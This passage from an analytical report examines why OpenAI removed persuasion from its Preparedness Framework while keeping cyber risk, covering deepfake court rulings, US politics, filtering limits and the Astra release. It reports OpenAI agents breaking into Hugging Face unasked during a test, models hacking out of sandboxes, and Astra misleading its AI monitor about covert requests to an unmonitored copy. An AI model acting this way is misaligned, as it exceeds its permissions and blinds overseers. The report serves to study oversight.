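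The argument from users' rights is the most convincing of these, because it doesn't require anyone to treat a chatbot as a speaker. Conway accepted a version of it while doubting that the output was speech. If higher courts agree, they will probably protect a persuasive political essay written by a model almost as fully as one written by a person. The argument would give less protection to an agent that breaks into a network, because its user receives stolen data or control of a machine.

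Megan Iorio of the Electronic Privacy Information Center took a middle position on the same panel. She said some of what developers do is expressive and a lot of it isn't, and that the difficulty is telling which is which. Kate Ruane of the Center for Democracy & Technology agreed that users have strong speech interests but pointed out that First Amendment rights have always had limits.

### California's deepfake laws

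Courts have said more about laws against deceptive political media. In September 2024 California passed two laws against election deepfakes, which are AI-made or altered media that appear to be real. AB 2839 applied to people who shared such material, and AB 2655 required large platforms to remove or label it. Christopher Kohls sued immediately. He had posted a video, labelled as parody, with an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice, but California's governor had said it should be illegal.

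Judge John Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California temporarily blocked AB 2839 in October 2024 and struck it down the following August in *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025). The law covered fake recordings that could damage a candidate or undermine confidence in an election, but not ones that flattered a candidate, so Mendez found that it discriminated by viewpoint as well as by subject. He accepted that California had a compelling interest in protecting elections, but not that the law was the least restrictive way to do it. Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), a page by Kohls's lawyers, says he faulted the state for turning to censorship instead of fact-checking and counter-speech.

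California had compared the law to rules against fraud. Mendez replied that fraud requires someone to rely on the lie and suffer an actual injury, and that an intention to "deceive and manipulate" isn't enough by itself. That reasoning would be a serious obstacle to any general American law against manipulation. A law against manipulative arguments would cover far more political speech than one against fake recordings.

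Mendez struck down AB 2655 for a different reason. He found that it conflicted with Section 230, a federal law that protects online services from liability for what their users post. That protection covers information "provided by another", so it may not help a developer whose own model wrote the text.

California has appealed the judgment on AB 2655, as Alliance Defending Freedom's *Answering Brief of Appellees Rumble Inc., Rumble Canada Inc., The Babylon Bee* (2026) shows. The state has agreed not to enforce that law against online services while the judgment stands. Kohls's lawyers list briefs up to March 2026 but no decision.

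The first of these rulings came six months before OpenAI dropped persuasion, so the company could have known that American courts were likely to be hostile to restrictions on political AI content. But the rulings limit what California can order and don't stop OpenAI from testing its models or refusing requests.

### The politics of early 2025

The law protected political speech just as strongly in December 2023, when OpenAI started tracking persuasion, but the politics had changed by April 2025. On 20 January 2025, President Trump signed an order called *Restoring Freedom of Speech and Ending Federal Censorship*. In it, he accused the previous administration of pressing social media companies to suppress speech under the guise of fighting misinformation. He barred federal officials from unconstitutionally restricting Americans' speech and told the attorney general to investigate what earlier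 officials had done.

The administration then cut much of the government's work against disinformation. In February the attorney general disbanded an FBI task force on foreign influence, and the federal cybersecurity agency put on leave staff who had worked on election disinformation. OpenAI published version 2 of its safety framework on 15 April. The next day the State Department announced it was closing its office for countering foreign disinformation, and on 18 April the National Science Foundation began cancelling grants, including some for research on misinformation.

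Meta announced in January that it would end its American fact-checking programme, saying it had censored too much. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, appeared at the White House the day after Trump signed the order to announce Stargate, an enormous data-centre project. A company in OpenAI's position might well have preferred not to publish a framework that treated persuasive political content as a catastrophic risk.

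This doesn't prove that politics caused the change. OpenAI must have started work on version 2 well before the week it appeared, and it had already said in February that it was reconsidering how it assessed persuasion. The order applied to federal officials and did not cover companies' safety tests. OpenAI did not cite free speech as a reason in the framework or in its announcement.

Two documents leave open the possibility that legal or free-speech concerns contributed to OpenAI's decision to drop persuasion. In version 2 of its safety framework, OpenAI says that it chooses its categories partly in light of "relevant legal and policy mandates", though it doesn't name any. Two months earlier, it had expanded the Model Spec, its rules for model behaviour. *OpenAI is rethinking how AI models handle controversial topics* reports that the new version emphasised "intellectual freedom", meaning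 that users should be able to explore and debate ideas without arbitrary restrictions. So OpenAI was thinking about free expression at the time, but this principle concerns what models will discuss, and the same Model Spec prohibits using them to manipulate political views.

That prohibition is a problem for the free-speech explanation. OpenAI removed a requirement to run tests, which put no direct limits on users, and kept its rules against political manipulation and campaigning. A company worried mainly about censorship would more likely have kept the tests and loosened the rules. OpenAI may have feared that a High rating would eventually require much broader restrictions, but no model had come close to that level.

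Google DeepMind's choice also counts against the First Amendment explanation, because it added its manipulation threshold in September 2025, under the same administration and constitution. European officials don't have to follow the First Amendment, yet some of them were moving in OpenAI's direction in spring 2025. Goldman and Kahn report that members of the European Parliament were worried about a draft of the EU's code of practice that made testing for disinformation and threats to democracy voluntary. The final code made testing for manipulation mandatory again.

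Goldman and Kahn also quote Oren Etzioni, who founded an organisation that fights AI-manipulated media, wondering whether OpenAI was "simply focused on chasing revenues". He gave no evidence, and OpenAI had kept other categories that could delay profitable releases. American politics may have made persuasion easier to drop, but there is no direct evidence that politics was the reason.

### Two pairs of requests

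Persuasion is difficult to restrict in practice, regardless of American law. In each pair of invented examples below, the first user is harmless and the second is not.

| User | Request | What a filter can see |
|---|---|---|
| A company's engineer | "Find the security flaw in this server program and fix it." | A request for a repair |
| A criminal | "Find the flaw and write code that takes over any server running this program." | A request for a working attack |
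| A local resident | "Write a letter persuading older voters to oppose closing the clinic." | Ordinary political writing |
| A paid operator who will post the letter under fifty invented names | The same request, word for word | Ordinary political writing |

A filter can separate the two hacking requests, though imperfectly, because the criminal asks for a working attack, which is more dangerous than a repair. But a repair shows where the flaw is, so the criminal could ask for the fix and write the attack himself. Some honest people also need working attacks, such as testers whom companies hire to break into their systems.

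A developer can give security testers access after checking who they are. A tester can show a contract or prove that the client owns the server, and few enough people need this help that checking them is feasible. OpenAI calls this "trust-based access". Giving defenders a powerful tool early can also make everyone safer, because attackers can't use a flaw on systems that have been updated to fix it.

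The two persuasion requests are identical, so no filter can distinguish them. A filter could catch the operator if he mentioned the invented names or asked for something with no honest purpose, such as a message telling voters the wrong polling day. A careful operator would do neither, so OpenAI would have to catch him later through his linked accounts.

Checking identities doesn't solve this problem either, because candidates, charities, teachers, salespeople and anyone with a complaint about the council all have good reasons to want a convincing letter. If OpenAI offered its most persuasive model only to approved campaigners, it would give them an advantage over their opponents. Defenders can warn voters about false claims, but they have no equivalent of a software patch that would make every voter immune to an argument before anyone uses it.

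Platforms faced the same difficulty with AB 2655. According to Alliance Defending Freedom, which represents some of the law's opponents, a California legislative committee noted concerns that no technology could determine whether content was "materially deceptive". Rumble, a video platform that challenged the law, receives about 12,000 hours of new video a day and uses human reviewers to enforce its rules. Those reviewers would have needed to know what at least 866 candidates had said and done. A developer looking for manipulative arguments would have a harder job, because an argument can be manipulative without containing a false statement.

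### Where persuasion becomes manipulation

Google DeepMind and the EU try to avoid restricting ordinary persuasion by covering only harmful manipulation. Philosophers disagree about how to define manipulation, but many think it bypasses a person's reasoning, whereas honest persuasion gives the person reasons to consider. Some also stress that manipulators hide what they are doing or exploit a particular weakness.

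The clinic letter shows why this line is hard to apply. Suppose it says, "If the clinic closes, the nearest emergency room will be forty minutes away." That is a frightening but good reason to oppose the closure if it is true, and a lie if the writer knows it is false. If the sentence is true but the writer sends the letter only to people who have recently had heart attacks, hoping they will panic, many people would call the letter manipulative. The words are the same in all three cases, so a filter would need information about the facts, the audience and the writer's intentions.

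Looking for emotional tactics doesn't help much either, because a public health campaign may use fear to discourage smoking and a charity may use guilt to raise money for famine relief.

A developer can restrict manipulation more easily when the model itself manipulates the person it is talking to. The developer can see the whole conversation, including any instruction to pursue a hidden goal, and can check whether the model lied about being human or invented a deadline. It can also train the model not to do these things without preventing users from writing one-sided essays. This makes Google DeepMind's threshold, which covers only direct interaction with the model, easier to enforce than OpenAI's old persuasion category would have been.

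### The cost of restricting hacking, and the option of only measuring

Restrictions on hacking help also block legitimate work. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI said only a small group of testers would get its most advanced cyber features. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reports that the company expected its safeguards to flag some harmless activity. The safeguards could slow or stop long tasks, including ones unrelated to security. OpenAI also acknowledged that the limits would keep some businesses and agencies from fixing weaknesses in their systems.

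OpenAI doesn't insist on a perfect filter before restricting a use of its models, but mistakes would be harder to defend in persuasion than in hacking. A security team that OpenAI wrongly blocks can apply for access and finish the job later, while a campaigner may lose the chance to answer an opponent before election day. If the mistakes affected one party more than another, OpenAI would be interfering in an election while trying to protect it.

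These arguments apply only to blocking persuasive output. Trials with paid volunteers measure persuasion without restricting anyone's speech, and OpenAI could have kept running them under a Research Category.

Even a worrying result wouldn't force OpenAI to censor political arguments. OpenAI says in version 2's change log that "reducing risk generally does not require reducing capability". It could protect the model's weights more carefully, hire more investigators, limit how many accounts one customer can run, or tell people clearly when they are talking to an AI. None of these measures depends on which side of an argument a user takes.

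OpenAI may have worried that a published High rating would lead politicians to demand restrictions, or that people suing the company would use it as evidence. Either worry would be a reason not to publish the rating, but has little to do with protecting users' speech.

A government that required such tests might face a constitutional challenge of its own. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit found that California probably couldn't force social media companies to report how they define and moderate categories such as hate speech and disinformation. A law requiring developers to publish persuasion scores would cover test results rather than opinions about controversial speech, but companies could still challenge it as compelled speech. OpenAI had been publishing its persuasion scores voluntarily, so it could have continued without raising that question.

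## What followed from keeping one and removing the other?

In August 2026, OpenAI slowed work on its Astra model, as its Preparedness Framework required, because the model might have become dangerously good at hacking. The framework would not have required a slowdown for a dangerously persuasive model, and OpenAI's formal assessments of dangerous capabilities no longer cover persuasion. The company still has rules against political manipulation and closes the accounts of people who break them, but it has no published way of deciding that a model is too persuasive to release.

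### From High to Critical

In version 2, OpenAI commits not to release a model that reaches the High threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. A model that reaches Critical also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it.

OpenAI released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, and says it strengthened its cyber safeguards with every launch after that. Under these safeguards, the model refuses some requests, automatic classifiers look for harmful ones that it accepts, and investigators search for misuse afterwards. With GPT-5.6, OpenAI added classifiers that read the model's internal activity as it writes, so the system can hold back a harmful answer before the user sees it.

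On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a conclusion it had reached the night before after a few days of tests and expert assessments. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company then paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and protected its weights with stronger encryption. It also began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training, and said it would ask government agencies and some safety organisations to test the model. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as the framework required.

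These measures took considerable computing power and delayed research. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the computing power needed for monitoring at roughly 20% of that used to run the monitored models. If the system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages staff, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. On 18 August, a significant number of research tasks were still on hold.

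OpenAI rated Astra Critical on 1 September and released it two days later, 27 days after the first warning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the assessments behind the rating, in which experts gave Astra a target and a goal but no hints. Astra broke out of a browser's protections in 29 hours, but the experts then found that this copy lacked some of the public version's defences. Astra adapted its attack to the public version in another 12 hours.

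Irregular, an outside security company, got more mixed results. Astra found serious, previously unknown flaws in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of its seven hardest challenges. OpenAI chose the rating that required more work from it, though a less cautious company might have used those results to argue for a rating of High.

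The released version of Astra helps attackers much less than the model could. In a test that involved writing exploits to prove that flaws were real, Astra completed 2.4% of the tasks with ordinary access and 92% with Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's access programme for vetted defenders. But GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated only High, completed 5% and 90%, so most of this restriction predates the Critical rating. The bigger changes with Astra were in monitoring and in resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to bypass a model's safety training. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

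OpenAI's own leadership decided that its safeguards were sufficient, after a recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group. A duty to delay is therefore weaker than it sounds, because the company that wants to release the model also judges whether it may. But OpenAI had to name the danger, pause some of its work and publish an account of what it had changed.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during a hacking test, though nobody had asked them to attack the company. The agents were not running on Astra. OpenAI had switched off its usual product safeguards for the test, and it believes they would have prevented the break-in. It was also not monitoring the model. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that OpenAI had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face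 breach*).

OpenAI had anticipated this kind of escape in version 2. The systems that contain a model are mostly software. A sandbox isolates the computer where the model runs its code, network rules block access to the internet, and access controls protect passwords and other models. A model that can find flaws in well-protected software may be able to find them in these systems too.

The framework therefore covers hacking both because criminals could misuse the model and because the model could use hacking to escape. OpenAI planned separate safeguards for each risk before releasing Astra. The risk of escape begins during development, when the model has no customers, so checking users' identities does not reduce it.

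OpenAI responded to the break-in with a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. It kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August and was still holding back some smaller experiments in September. Its monitoring had concentrated on the work it considered riskiest, and it extended this to all reinforcement learning and evaluations that give tools to models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol.

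The break-in also shows that tracking a risk in the framework isn't enough to prevent it. OpenAI had been tracking hacking for more than two and a half years and had already identified escape as a reason to care about it, but failed to see that one of its own models already posed that danger. The incident supports Stein-Perlman's criticism in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the planned safeguards against misaligned models were inadequate, and that OpenAI didn't say how confident it had to be that its safeguards worked.

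Deception, like hacking, could help a model escape. In one test, OpenAI told Astra to secretly send requests to an unmonitored copy of a model while doing legitimate work. Astra succeeded partly by describing the change as a small, permitted experiment, which the AI system monitoring it didn't treat as suspicious. Giving a misleading explanation is closer to persuasion than to hacking. The test is limited evidence, since Astra was following instructions and had to fool another model instead of a person. OpenAI reports it as a monitoring problem, so it can study this kind of deception without a persuasion category.

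### The framework OpenAI promised

On 18 August, OpenAI said it would revise the Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the rewrite was already under way. The company's announcement discusses monitoring, alignment, and security during training and release, but doesn't mention persuasion.

OpenAI doesn't appear to have published the revision by early December. On 28 September, it argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, and said it was still working on a framework to put such practices into writing. OpenAI's *Safety* news page lists no new framework among its announcements from 7 October to 9 November. On 18 November, the company published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which describes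 its use of sandboxes, alignment tests and monitoring from research to release.

These documents suggest that the revision will mostly focus on keeping control of capable models during training. Persuasion could still return as a tracked risk, perhaps covering a model's influence on its overseers, but OpenAI has given no public sign that it plans to track models' influence on the public again.

### What replaced the persuasion category

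The Model Spec, one of the policies that OpenAI said would cover persuasion, limits how its models behave. OpenAI can check whether a model refuses a manipulative request, but that check doesn't measure how persuasive the model would be if someone got around the refusal.

Its rules on political use are more closely connected to the abandoned tests. In January 2024, OpenAI banned applications for political campaigning and lobbying, saying it didn't yet know how effective its tools might be for personalised persuasion. It kept the ban in October 2025, when it merged its product rules into a single list that also prohibits election interference and attempts to discourage people from voting. So OpenAI kept a precaution it had adopted because of uncertainty about persuasion, but stopped requiring the tests that could have reduced that uncertainty. Depending on the results, those tests might have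 justified loosening the ban or enforcing it more strictly.

Misuse investigations have continued, with a report on "false front" operations in October 2026, but they begin only once someone is misusing a model. In 2025, Mowshowitz argued that a preparedness framework exists to track risks long before they become problems.

OpenAI has also continued its public work on where media comes from. The policy agenda it published in June has a section on deepfakes and content provenance (OpenAI, 2026).

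The most substantial development is in emotional reliance, a user's unhealthy dependence on a chatbot. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI ran long conversations in which simulated users tried to draw out bad responses, and measured the share of Astra's messages that complied with OpenAI's policies. Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol. Under OpenAI's rules, its models should not encourage exclusive or dependency-forming relationships with users of any age. OpenAI also trains Astra not to engage in romantic role-play with users under 18 or present itself as a substitute for their real relationships.

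These tests address part of what OpenAI left out when it dropped persuasion. A lonely user who relies on a chatbot for company may be easier to influence, and reports on political propaganda may never mention the person most at risk. But the tests examine whether Astra encourages dependence, not how well it could exploit dependence for a fraudster who had bypassed its training. They also share the weaknesses of other tests that use simulated people.

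### System cards before and after

In January 2025, OpenAI's *o3-mini System Card* still included persuasion tests with human participants. OpenAI had run two of them on a near-final version of the model and judged the results valid for the released version. This was a reasonable way to save time, because the last changes were small, and it shows that human trials are hard to fit into a release schedule.

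The persuasion tests seem to have disappeared along with the category. The dangerous-capability assessment in Astra's card covers biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, but includes no test of whether Astra can change people's minds. The card compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol at attacking a browser and troubleshooting a virology experiment, but doesn't show whether Astra is more persuasive than GPT-4.5. Outside researchers can test persuasion, but usually only after the public has access to the model.

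The table compares OpenAI's treatment of the two subjects in late 2026.

| | Offensive cyber | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | High and Critical | None |
| Test before release | Required for every covered release | No required test of persuasive ability, though OpenAI tests related behaviour such as encouraging emotional reliance |
| Duty to delay | No release until OpenAI judges the safeguards sufficient; at Critical, safeguards during development too | None |
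| Public reporting | A rating and test results in the system card | Reports on banned accounts, but no rating |

OpenAI's framework for regulators adds little to the right-hand column, since it names harmful manipulation but sets no tiers for it.

If OpenAI had learned in August 2026 that Astra was twice as persuasive as its predecessor, it could have delayed the release, warned the public or trained the model to be more restrained. It could also have done nothing without breaking any commitment in the Preparedness Framework. For hacking, the mere possibility of Critical capability obliged the company to act.

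Keeping cyber and removing persuasion may not have changed any release so far, because OpenAI had never rated a model above Medium for persuasion. But if the persuasion category had remained, OpenAI would have had to decide in 2026 whether a model that can out-persuade champion debaters counts as a "country-wide change agent", the beta's standard for High. It could have argued that winning a text conversation is far from changing a country, but without the category it never had to argue this in public.

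### Does a place in the framework reinforce itself?

One explanation for the growing gap is that listing a danger in the framework creates reasons to keep it there. A company that has promised to track a danger needs staff to build tests and safeguards for it. The tests produce results that outsiders can discuss, and the safeguards give the company a way to respond to a high score. When the company next revises its framework, the danger looks measurable and manageable. A danger it has dropped gets none of this work and may still look too poorly understood to include.

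OpenAI's cyber tests fit this pattern. By the time it assessed Astra, OpenAI had retired two older tests because models had become too good at them. It was using four public benchmarks and two of its own. Four private companies tried to find jailbreaks. One part of OpenAI's automated search for jailbreaks in cyber and biology used the equivalent of about 200,000 hours on a high-end AI chip.

But models were also becoming much better at hacking, so OpenAI might have spent this money even if it had dropped cyber from its framework. Biology is more useful evidence because, like persuasion, it is hard to measure. OpenAI kept biology in the framework, and its biology tests improved. For Astra, it introduced three new tests of advanced biological design, which use unpublished experimental data so that the model can't have memorised the answers. It surveyed 14 outside experts to help set the warning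 levels, and held a two-day workshop with 25 scientific and biosecurity leaders to refine its threat models. It also found a flaw in an old test that asked models which of five proteins would bind to a target. OpenAI hadn't told the models that only one would bind, but some worked it out from a label in the test's files.

Persuasion got no such programme in the Preparedness Framework, and in May 2026 OpenAI still described its approach to manipulation as early-stage. Google DeepMind, however, connected large human trials to its exploratory threshold. A framework entry can therefore encourage a company to improve its measurements, even if the entry's threshold is vague at first.

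Outside attention may strengthen the effect. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes how the company invited four research organisations in November 2026 to examine its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from the inside. They will probably find problems that OpenAI has to fix in areas where it already has the most staff and systems. American lawmakers were also stepping up work on an "AI Kill Switch" bill after a series of security failures, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), from Representative Lieu's office.

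The break-in at Hugging Face may have been part of this cycle. The agents were taking a hacking test. OpenAI runs such tests partly because it tracks hacking, and the break-in gave it a strong reason to track hacking more closely. But the test exposed an ability the model really had, so OpenAI did not invent the danger to justify tracking it.

The timing is a serious problem for this theory. When OpenAI made its choice, persuasion and nuclear risk had been in the framework for as long as hacking. If being in the framework were enough to protect a category, OpenAI would have kept all three. It might have built up more expertise in hacking than in persuasion by then, but it doesn't publish its staffing or spending for each category, so outsiders can't check.

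Anthropic's approach is another difficulty, since it tests and restricts its models' hacking skills even though its voluntary policy has no cyber threshold. A company evidently doesn't need a formal category to take hacking seriously, partly because it can sell powerful security tools to defenders and partly because a break-in can damage its own systems. OpenAI has similar motives and launched GPT-6 Cyber in November 2026, but it has less commercial reason to measure how well its models could manipulate people.

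The theory therefore explains the gap that opened after April 2025 better than the decision itself. More research might not have strengthened the case for tracking persuasion. Regular tests might have shown that better models had little additional influence outside the laboratory, which would have given OpenAI a much better defence of its decision than the one it published. If OpenAI reconsiders persuasion in the revised framework, it will have to rely largely on trials that others ran.
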